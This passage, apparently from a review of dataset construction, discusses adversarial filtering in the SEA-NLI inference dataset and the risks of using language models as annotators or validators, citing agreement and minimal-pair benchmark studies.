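The researchers then tried to keep only pairs that two classifiers both got wrong: a simple one that counted words and a strong NLI model with little knowledge of the region. In the first round, 2.07% of 23,712 pairs passed. GPT-5.2 rewrote the others, and three more rounds added about 3.3%. This low rate does not measure artifacts, because the NLI model had access to both texts and may often have made the right inference.

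By these percentages, about 1,280 pairs passed, but the final dataset has 2,160. Some pairs must have been kept without passing, perhaps because the easier part of the dataset keeps all three hypotheses for each premise. Chomphooyod and colleagues report no remaining shortcuts. However, a filter that removes the pairs a classifier gets right can leave pairs whose words point to the wrong label. A low score from a similar classifier afterwards is therefore not good evidence that the text is free of clues.

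### Models as judges

Native speakers checked the SEA-NLI pairs and changed 8.89% of the labels. Recent work on other tasks gives reasons for caution about replacing such checkers with a model, though a model would have been cheaper. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested whether a language model could replace one human annotator on a panel without lowering the panel's agreement. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). A pass is also weaker evidence that a model can replace an annotator when the human annotators agree little with one another.

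Difficulty matters as well as agreement when the dataset will serve as a test. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studied pairs of nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, and found that language models score higher on the pairs when a language model has validated them. A likely reason is that a model used as a judge rejects some of the pairs that other models would also get wrong.

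The same could happen in NLI. In one example from Chomphooyod and colleagues, the premise is that Dan bought a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the hypothesis is that he bought a bedding item. The correct label is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian. A judge who didn't know this might choose entailment, and the dataset would have a wrong label or lose the pair.
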